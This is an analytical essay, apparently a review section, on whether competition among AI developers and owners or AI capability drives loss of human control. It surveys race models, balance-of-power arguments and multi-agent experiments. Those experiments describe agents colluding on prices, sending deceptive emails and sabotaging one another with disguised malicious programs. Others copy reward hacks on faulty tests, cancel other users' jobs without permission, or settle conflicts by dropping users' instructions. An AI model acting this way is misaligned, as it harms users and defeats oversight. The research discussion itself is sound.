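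A defender of the paper answered by describing a contest between two teams. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same order but adds that its human members must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives the week, the first team wins, but its human members are no longer in charge. Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive, and why the extra condition should put the second team at much of a disadvantage if its AI was aligned.

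Greenblatt then worked out what would happen if alignment was still unsolved. Suppose the careful team is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If it stops for a month to work on alignment, it still finishes first only if it was more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance. If the month's work succeeds half the time, careful people end up in charge in one case in six. Without the need to stop, they would have won about half the time. Greenblatt blamed the result on the failure to align the AI, which is reasonable, but in this example the race also makes that failure harder to repair, because a careful team with no rival could spend a year on the work.

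The competitive disadvantage of supervising AI depends on what people want from the supervision. Having to approve every step would ruin a company whose competitors decide things in seconds. Greenblatt asked only that the AI answer honestly when its owners ask where the company is heading, and change course if they tell it to. A company can keep this level of supervision while delegating nearly every decision. Nobody yet knows whether it would be good enough for companies that run almost entirely on AI.

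### Power for a few people

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, from August 2025, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. Like Wiblin, he objects that people would still own the AI and receive its income, and he adds that AI could invest that income for them. He sees no reason for competition to make owners hand over their property, because an owner can let an AI earn as much as possible without any oversight and still keep what it earns. If AI systems were paid, competition between copies might push wages down to the cost of the computers the copies run on, and governments could tax anything left over.

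*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for what AI agents do, suggests that if an AI runs a company well, the owner might let it use part of the company's assets for its own goals, as a sort of salary. Competition could lead owners to do this, since those who paid might get better work. But an AI that works better for a salary has goals its owner doesn't share, so the example isn't about fully aligned AI.

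Ownership matters so much because people may have nothing else to bargain with. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI systems that need something from people and compete to get it. Competition raises people's share of the gains, just as wages rise when several employers want the same worker. Once the systems no longer need people, what people supply is worth nothing, however many systems there are.

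Davidson also argued that the few dozen people he expected to control the leading governments and AI companies could avoid losing power through competition. If alignment is solved, they could ask a truthful AI whether their rivalry was about to make them lose power, and they would have a strong reason to stop if it was. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a rival who cheated. At worst, they could shelter in bunkers while their AI systems fought, then take what was left. Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite solved alignment was about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

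For most people, though, being ruled by a few dozen owners would be hard to tell apart from losing control to AI, although somebody could still correct or stop the systems. Davidson also accepts that owners might reach this position without plotting to seize power, by letting markets and politics take their course after other people's work had lost its value. The competition view could therefore be right that competition would disempower nearly everyone, though not the owners.

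The remedy would also be different, because the problem would be who owns AI. Among other measures, Davidson suggests that the state give everyone money raised by taxing AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns.

Kulveit replied that ownership is a weaker protection than it looks, because it depends on a state to enforce it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Duvenaud made a similar point to Wiblin about monarchs who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. One reader objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. That history looks at least as much like a violent takeover as gradual disempowerment, although later monarchs gave up powers peacefully.

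Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with the best advice. He added that someone who loses their savings today can still earn a living, but couldn't if nobody needed their work. Another reader answered that the rules on investment restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The people who benefit are those allowed to invest, which is closer to Davidson's prediction than to Duvenaud's.

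Kulveit's more serious objection was about whom a government's AI would obey. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. If it serves the state as an institution, the president may end up signing whatever it proposes. Davidson asked why presidents wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. In a democracy the law might well forbid that, with good reason, but a law that protects citizens from a dictator could also make it harder for any human to redirect the system.

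### When owners prefer not to know

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular customers. The systems don't seek power, but they are misaligned enough to use most of what they produce for purposes that no person values. People who refuse to use them fall behind. Those who use them come to believe that it's fine for AI to take a growing share, or that what happens in 20 years isn't their concern. Eventually, an owner has to deploy AI that keeps over 99% of the value for itself to compete.

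Agreements between countries fail in this version because neither side can check the other's AI. To be sure that a foreign AI would keep a promise, a country's own AI would have to inspect the foreign system's code and all of its training data. The other country refuses because it can't verify the inspecting AI either and fears that the inspector would pass on secrets.

He then asked whether anything like this could happen with alignment solved. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, and companies would sell them what they liked. Governments might want systems that justified what they were already doing. A company that didn't want to admit it was selling such AI might stop using truthful AI internally, and then even its managers would get no warning. The few people who still wanted the truth could invest wisely and keep their share of the world's wealth,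 but if that share was under 1%, everyone else would outvote them.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely. AI has to be truthful about things customers can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to things they can't. Staff at AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep an honest system for their own use.

The researcher Steven Byrnes has a simpler version of the same worry, which he calls conservation of wisdom. An AI that gives people what they want doesn't make them any wiser about what to want. Leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to end a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

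This is a better argument for the competition view than the one about missed check-ins, because it doesn't require any AI to drift from its instructions. A chief executive can order an AI to win the market this year, knowing that the AI will be almost impossible to control later, and an obedient AI will do it. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up.

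Christiano's partial answer was that people who care less about the long-term future will have less influence over it, but that this is a loss only for them, since people who do care can still compete. The answer works if a large enough group takes good advice. It works less well for treaties and wars, where a minority that refuses can ruin the outcome for everyone else.

Kulveit's co-author gave the most weight to another possibility, that safe AI will perform much worse than unsafe AI. Even if researchers knew how to align a system, companies might not do it, because their competitors didn't. This possibility violates the assumption that every AI obeys its owner, but it may be the most likely way for competition to cause a loss of control. Competition and misalignment would then be about equally to blame.

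### Can human values compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the long-term version of this question in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He conceded that human workers won't be able to compete with AI in the long run, but this doesn't mean that human values can't compete. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it and the children benefit. AI could similarly work for everyone under the direction of human values.

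Carlsmith then separated two problems that people often treat as one. One is competition like an arms race, where both sides would usually prefer smaller arsenals and so would benefit from an agreement. He was fairly optimistic that better technology would make such agreements easier. He was more worried about the other problem, rivals that want to race. His example was "locusts", beings whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would gain nothing they cared about from a deal to slow down.

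Against such rivals, people would have to rely on what Christiano calls strategy-stealing, which means copying whatever a rival does to gain power and then using that power for something better. Sometimes they can't copy the rival, because they may refuse to lie or kill, and they have fragile bodies to protect. They may also stop to consider whether a plan is right while somebody else carries it out.

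Thrift alone wouldn't give the locusts much of an advantage. The savings formula implies that people who spent 1% of their income on themselves would still have 91% of their original share after the economy had grown 10,000-fold, even if everyone else spent nothing. Scruples could reduce their share far more, particularly in a war that left only one winner.

Carlsmith's talk was about the very distant future and deliberately set aside the next hundred years, so it offers little evidence about how soon any of this might matter. He tentatively concluded that the best futures would need firm limits on some kinds of competition, including a ban on creating locust-like AI. This also frightened him, because a government able to enforce such limits everywhere could become a tyranny. Most people would then have no say over AI because of the power someone had built up to control competition.

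## Whether many AI systems would restrain one another

Some researchers would rely on competition rather than trust a government strong enough to limit it, because several powerful AI systems might each stop the others from taking over. If these researchers are right, the rivalry that the competition view blames for the loss of control could help people keep control.

### The balance-of-power argument

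The engineer Eric Drexler has developed this idea in the most detail. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as many services, each built for a limited task, instead of a single agent with plans of its own. His essay *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) rejects the common assumption that several very capable systems would inevitably act together against people. Suppose a city asks one AI to redesign its power grid and several others to look for dangers in the design. A harmful design gets through only if every checker misses the danger or doesn't report it. Drexler argued that systems would find it hard to coordinate to hide a danger if they differ in training and role, can't communicate privately and don't remember past interactions with one another.

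The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion in a draft paper. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if many survive, roughly 10% of them will be on people's side. Even a minority could help, since small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. They accept that a long war among AI systems could kill people as bystanders, but on balance they favour several systems over one.

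This argument depends on the systems failing independently. If each of 20 systems has a separate 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the same flaw in training affects them all, that probability is still only 10%.

Copies of one model don't fail independently. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes 30 agents that began building a computer game at the same time, 18 of which chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated game where each agent could cooperate or betray the others, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. Models from different companies differ more than copies do, but they learn from much of the same text by similar methods. The real figure is probably between 10% and 88%, and nobody has a good way to estimate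 it.

### Bargains that leave people out

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity. Each could examine the others' code to work out whether they would keep a promise. People couldn't follow that reasoning, and they have no code to show. Setting the systems against one another would therefore stop working once they were capable enough to make such deals.

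European history offers a precedent. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria reduced the tension among themselves by each taking part of Poland, and after two more partitions, in 1793 and 1795, no Polish state was left. The balance among the great powers did not protect Poland because they could maintain it by dividing Polish territory. Belgium did better after 1839, when the powers guaranteed its neutrality, because each preferred an independent Belgium to one controlled by a rival.

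AI systems would have reason to restrain one another if each lost something when another took people's property, as in Belgium's case, but they could instead agree on how to divide it, as in Poland's. People would be safer if they had useful work to offer, though the model of mutual dependence discussed earlier suggests that this protection disappears once AI no longer needs what people supply.

Yudkowsky's objection assumes that AI systems could verify one another's promises. But nobody can yet reliably tell from a modern AI's internals how it will behave, and a system might show its rivals a harmless version of itself while running a different one. Davidson's rival countries faced much the same difficulty. Superintelligent systems might overcome it, but there is no evidence yet that they could.

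A bigger weakness in Drexler's proposal is that its safeguards make agents less useful to their owners by limiting what the agents remember of past dealings and how freely they talk with other companies' agents. A firm that wipes its agents' memories after every task may lose business to one that doesn't. Competition could therefore lead firms to drop these safeguards against collusion unless the law requires every firm to keep them.

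Today's agents already make deals at other people's expense. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each had to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny, much as simpler pricing software has done. Shoppers benefit from having several sellers only if those sellers compete.

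Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible instructions. Three copies of the same model each had four hours to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging it. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes. One disguised its malicious program as a system health monitor.

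The endings varied widely between models. In 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many truces, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to step in, which is what their owners would want. But in several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. The agent that won had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

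The contest is a small example of the bargain that Yudkowsky describes. It settled the conflict, but two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, and nobody had consulted them. The agents were copies of one model, which probably made agreement easier, and not getting the programming language one asked for is a minor loss. Still, the experiment shows that AI systems can make peace with one another without doing what people asked.

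### What decides whether one system dominates

AI systems can restrain one another only if several of them survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one system or several would come to dominate. In their simple model, the first power-seeking AI has a reason to disable any rival that could later stop it, and a rival that begins later has a reason to prepare a defence.

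In the model, the outcome depends on three lengths of time: the lag between the first AI and the second (*L*), the time an attack takes (*A*) and the time a defence takes (*D*). The second AI's defence is ready at *L* + *D*, so the first AI dominates if *A* < *L* + *D*. The model assumes that both AIs take equally long to become capable of attack or defence, so that time cancels out.

If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the probability falls to about 0.3%, even allowing for some uncertainty in each number.

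The model also shows what faster AI might do. The times in this table are invented, and are in days.

| Situation | Lag | Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals, slow attack | 20 | 90 | 30 | Several survive (90 > 50) |
| The same rivals, with AI working ten times faster | 20 | 9 | 3 | One dominates (9 < 23) |
| Faster AI and a much shorter lag | 3 | 9 | 3 | Several survive (9 > 6) |

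Speeding up attack and defence by the same factor helps the leading project, because the time lag between projects stays the same and the leader can do more within it. A balance of power that was stable with slow AI could therefore collapse as AI speeds up, unless the lag also shrinks.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attack to be quicker than defence, in which case one AI dominates whatever the lag. Someone attacking a computer system needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. But a defender who spends enough to find nearly every flaw can gain the advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect shorter lags when more companies are trying to build such AI.

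If defence is quicker, the outcome depends on how far apart the leading developers are when AI first becomes capable of such an attack. Public models give only a rough idea of this gap, because companies also have unreleased ones. No one knows how long an AI would need to disable all its rivals. If it took a month, rivals three months behind would be disabled, but rivals one week behind might not be. The model of this contest also leaves out people, who might detect a dangerous AI and switch it off before it had disabled its rivals.

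### Experiments that introduce rivalry

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI systems into three kinds. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems may collude when people want them to compete. Because coordination can fail without rivalry, an experiment with many agents directly tests the competition view only if researchers vary the rivalry among the agents.

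In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, based on a real product, candidate or news story. Another model played 20 people with different personalities, who chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the preferred versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

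A third model checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| False claims in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
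| False claims in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The widely quoted 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's posts became more accurate. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

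Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training worked outside the simulation. But a company with no rivals might also train its model on whatever customers liked. To isolate the effect of rivalry, El and Zou would have needed a comparison group trained to please customers who had no other seller to choose. Their experiment shows that training for approval can make a model less honest, but not how much competition adds to that effect.

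Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a longer contest in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They ran 20 simulations, usually with four agents, in which the agents operated competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. The agents set prices, bought stock and emailed one another. Of their 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. About two-thirds of these were false claims, and about a fifth involved collusion. The agents' instructions did not tell them to deceive anyone or to be honest.

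Bad behaviour seemed to provoke more of it. An agent that had recently received a misleading or manipulative email from a rival had 1.65 times the usual odds of sending one back. Some of the apparent deceit may have been careless bookkeeping, though. Where the agents' reasoning was available, it confirmed a dishonest intention in only 33 of 218 cases, but this reasoning was a summary and may have left out some intentions. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments in their bank records, and in most cases they had looked at those records within the past simulated day.

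In other studies, rivalry had less effect than the competition view might suggest. *The Energy Society* (2026) compared agents working for themselves with agents working for the group. Those working for themselves gave more self-serving advice and sometimes asked for donations, but they rarely gave up a chance to earn in order to sabotage a rival.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) tested models alone and in a tournament. Mistral Large's score for openly acknowledging its harmful choices fell from about 55% in normal solo runs to 31% when it was short of money and 18% in the tournament. Yet the models that won the tournament were among those that behaved safely, and competition selects for harmful behaviour only if it helps a system win.

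A developer's choices can also matter more than the incentives. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, which presents the same kind of choice the two insurance firms faced. Anthropic's models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time, and Google's 8% to 57%, depending on the model.

Some models act like rivals even when they have no reason to compete. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found models that deliberately withheld help from other agents although they lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in a setting with no market. Researchers could easily mistake such habits for an effect of competition unless they include a comparison group that has no reason to compete.

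### More agents without rivalry

Tomašev and colleagues suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents that pass work to one another, even though no single agent is generally intelligent. Testing each agent alone might then reveal little about what the network could do. The paper proposes controlled markets for agents, with records of what they do and ways to hold them to account. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues write of agents inside one organisation: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

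*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model with one shared goal. In one task, they built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

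Teams of agents saved more money than single agents but missed more sepsis cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by a team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Greater capability therefore did not make teams consistently safer or consistently more dangerous.

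Much of the problem in the sepsis task arose because nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Team members were less likely to test the finished version or fix the faults they found. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models, but it fell to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

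The results give some reason to doubt that AI systems will check one another. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. Putting one agent in charge of safety, and having the manager write a safety document, worked much better. Drexler's checkers would differ from one another more than nine copies of one model do, but each might still assume that another had checked.

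*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everybody. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their work. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%.

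GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. This inaction resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task more than fierce competition.

The users in this experiment wanted different things, but the separate agents also had less information than the single agent, and there were more of them to coordinate. The result therefore doesn't show whether rivalry, missing information or coordination mattered. In another setting, where agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The patients still competed for the same appointments, so rivalry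 can't have been the main obstacle there.

### Cheating that spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which code could pass only by a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed it.

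When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The number of agents didn't explain the difference, since only 2 of the 159 agents tested in teams of 256 with no earlier work to look at cheated. Rivalry didn't explain it either, because no agent lost anything when a teammate passed.

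An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

Some of the results support the balance-of-power argument. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, only 12 cheated, and after a second warning only 2 did. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

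The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study, with different tasks, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, a group of models from different developers may be more likely to include one that objects.

Objections may be rarer outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real attack in which agents used a message board to share ways of breaking into computers. It found no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the others. An agent may have objected without leaving a record, but mutual restraint evidently didn't prevent the attack.

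Copying could matter indirectly to the competition view. If one firm's AI gains from breaking a rule, other firms' systems may learn to do the same by seeing that it worked, and rivalry would give their owners a reason to tolerate it. These experiments show how quickly such copying can happen, but they don't test whether rivalry leads owners to tolerate it.

### An experiment that would vary both causes

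No study here varies both capability and rivalry and then measures whether people can still correct the systems. Li, Acquisti and colleagues come closest, comparing 12 models' results in the vending contest with the same models' results when running a business alone. Average profit was $1,447 with competitors and $3,076 without. But they didn't measure dishonesty in the solo runs, so the comparison can't show whether competition made the models behave worse.

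In the contest, the models' capability and dishonesty were almost uncorrelated (−0.07, where 0 means no relationship). With only 12 models, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a limited resource. The study varied how sophisticated the agents were and how many of them the resource could serve, from one to six. The more sophisticated groups overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, but less often when it was plentiful.

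The comparison favoured the simplest group. Its members made no judgements and used the resource with a probability that the researcher had matched to its capacity, which the other agents didn't know. "Sophisticated" meant that the agents used different models and could adapt, not that they were better at planning or persuasion. The models were tiny by current standards, although Johnson reports that larger commercial models did even worse in the same game.

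A better experiment could use a simulated market of four firms, each with a human owner and an AI manager. In half the runs, owners would be paid according to their firm's results. In the other half, they would be paid according to their firm's rank, and the lowest-ranked firm would close. The number of firms and the average payment would stay the same. Firms couldn't see one another's decisions, so copying couldn't explain a difference between the two halves.

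The researchers would also use a weaker AI manager in half the runs of each kind and a stronger one in the rest. Ideally both would be the same model given different amounts of time to reason, since models of different generations also differ in their training. No existing AI is better than people at everything, but the researchers could increase the AI manager's advantage over the owners by choosing owners who knew little about the business.

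Owners could check their AI's decisions, but checking would take time. Halfway through, the researchers would tell every owner to change the firm's aim, and later to take all decisions back from the AI. They would record how many decisions the owners had handed over, whether the AI followed the new aim, and what each firm lost by returning to human management.

If capability is the main cause, the stronger AI would more often resist or misreport the change to its goal, even without rivalry. If competition is the main cause, owners paid by rank would stop checking the AI and delay taking decisions back from it, even if it obeyed every order. If failures were common only when a strong AI was combined with strong rivalry, people could prevent many of them by addressing either one.

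The researchers would need about 200 runs of each of the four kinds to distinguish reliably between a failure rate of 10% and one of 20%. With four owners per run, that comes to 3,200 people. Using AI models as the owners would be much cheaper, but it wouldn't show how people behave when their own money is at stake. Good behaviour by the stronger AI wouldn't refute the capability view, because an AI waiting for a better opportunity would also obey.

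A useful further experiment would let some groups of owners vote on a binding minimum of human review. The competition view holds that rivals can foresee the outcome and still fail to stop, and none of these experiments has given people the chance to show otherwise.

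## How the race to build AI connects the two causes

Competition can also cause people to lose control before any firm delegates a decision to AI, by pushing a developer to build or release a system that nobody can control. For example, a laboratory might learn that a rival is close behind, cut its safety testing from six months to two, and release a system whose goals it has misjudged. Many writers see this pressure on developers as the main reason competition matters.

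In a development race, one laboratory's mistake might be enough to cause a loss of control, even if no other organisation used its system. The two insurance firms faced a different danger. Their AI did what they wanted, and neither firm alone could have put the whole economy beyond people's control.

Supporters of the capability view can accept this account too. The disagreement is about how much danger would remain if there were no race.

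### A race in which carelessness helps a team win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the race with a simple model. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

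Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. It can raise its safety until the follower would rather gamble than lose:

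1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − *d*, because it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions.
2. If the follower wins at just under that level, its chance of success is almost *s* − *d*, and this is also the value it expects from winning.
3. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), which is the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success.
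4. The follower therefore gambles if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

So in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead (*d*) of 0.25 and enmity (*e*) of 1, its safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. At an enmity of 0.25 or less, the leader takes every precaution and there is no risk. The follower never wins in these cases, but the leader cuts its precautions because the follower might gamble.

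The paper also calculates the average risk when the teams' capabilities are random. The table uses the paper's formulas, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity set to 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

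The race here usually becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or when teams have more information about capability. Teams that know they are almost level have the strongest reason to cut precautions, while teams that know nothing have to allow for a large gap. But when enmity is low, for example, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

### What the model assumes about the technology

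In their model, Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI would be so capable that it would certainly cause a disaster if its builders took no precautions. If total carelessness carried only a 2% chance of disaster, no race could raise the risk above 2%. Races to release video games, for example, lead to games that crash rather than to disasters.

The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by slowing down enough. Without a race, the risk would therefore be zero, so all the risk in the model comes from rivalry. MIRI would reject this assumption because it expects even a careful developer with no rivals to fail with today's methods.

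Suppose the model also caps safety at 0.6, the most that the best available methods can achieve. Without a race, the risk is then 40%. In a race with a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 1, it is still 75%, so the race adds 35 percentage points. If the cap is 0.2, the risk is 80% with or without a race. The worse the methods are, the less a race adds to the risk, so people who disagree about how reliable training is will also disagree about how much harm a race does.

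*Catastrophe through Chaos*, an essay by a member of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, describes a case between these extremes, in which developers can align AI well enough to make it a great commercial and military advantage but don't know how to align superintelligence. At least three companies are within six months of one another. Their systems sometimes deceive people, but are so useful that everyone keeps deploying them. The companies' partial success at alignment gives them more reason to race.

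The essay's author expects war, misuse, seizures of power and uncontrolled AI to become serious dangers at about the same time, and would have liked to name one as much more important than the others but couldn't. That is reasonable for someone predicting which disaster comes first. There could still be a main cause in the sense of the most useful thing to change, because slowing the race might reduce several of these dangers together.

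### When rivals have a reason to slow down

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, but real companies can watch one another and change their plans. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety improves at its own steady pace. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

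Whether the firms race depends on how that risk compares with the growth they would give up by slowing down. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it develops AI at full speed, minus 1 if its rival also does so, and safety improves at half of full speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety, each gives up growth of 0.5. If one slows alone, it gives up growth of 1. These two numbers are the model's thresholds:

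- If the danger, expressed as a rate of disaster, is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain restraint and they race.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If it is above 1, endless racing by both firms isn't stable, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival doesn't.

Fear of disaster can therefore restrain firms that care only about profit, even without a law. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related point about countries, that racing by one side makes the other more likely to race. Those who favour racing overlook this effect when they treat it as the best choice whatever the other side does.

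This is only partly reassuring, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. A risk too small to slow them down could still be far too large for everyone else. And if safety is far enough behind, the leader never stops racing, even when both firms would hold back in better conditions, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost it too much. Restraint can therefore fail when AI is furthest ahead of people's ability to control it, which is the situation that most worries people who hold the capability view.

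Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, restraint may last only if the rival can react quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race will encourage secrecy, so a race could make itself harder to stop.

In the earlier model, information usually increases the danger. The results differ because a team that makes only one choice can use information only to decide whether to gamble, while a firm that can respond to its rival can also use it to detect cheating. AI companies seem closer to the second case, since they change their plans all the time.

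*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the effect of racing. By its estimates, three competing laboratories would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a common rule limited how much computing power they used for research, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

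The 18-month and 75% figures are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these results are illustrations, not forecasts. The results also depend on safety research steadily making AI less dangerous, because without that progress, going slower would only prolong the danger.

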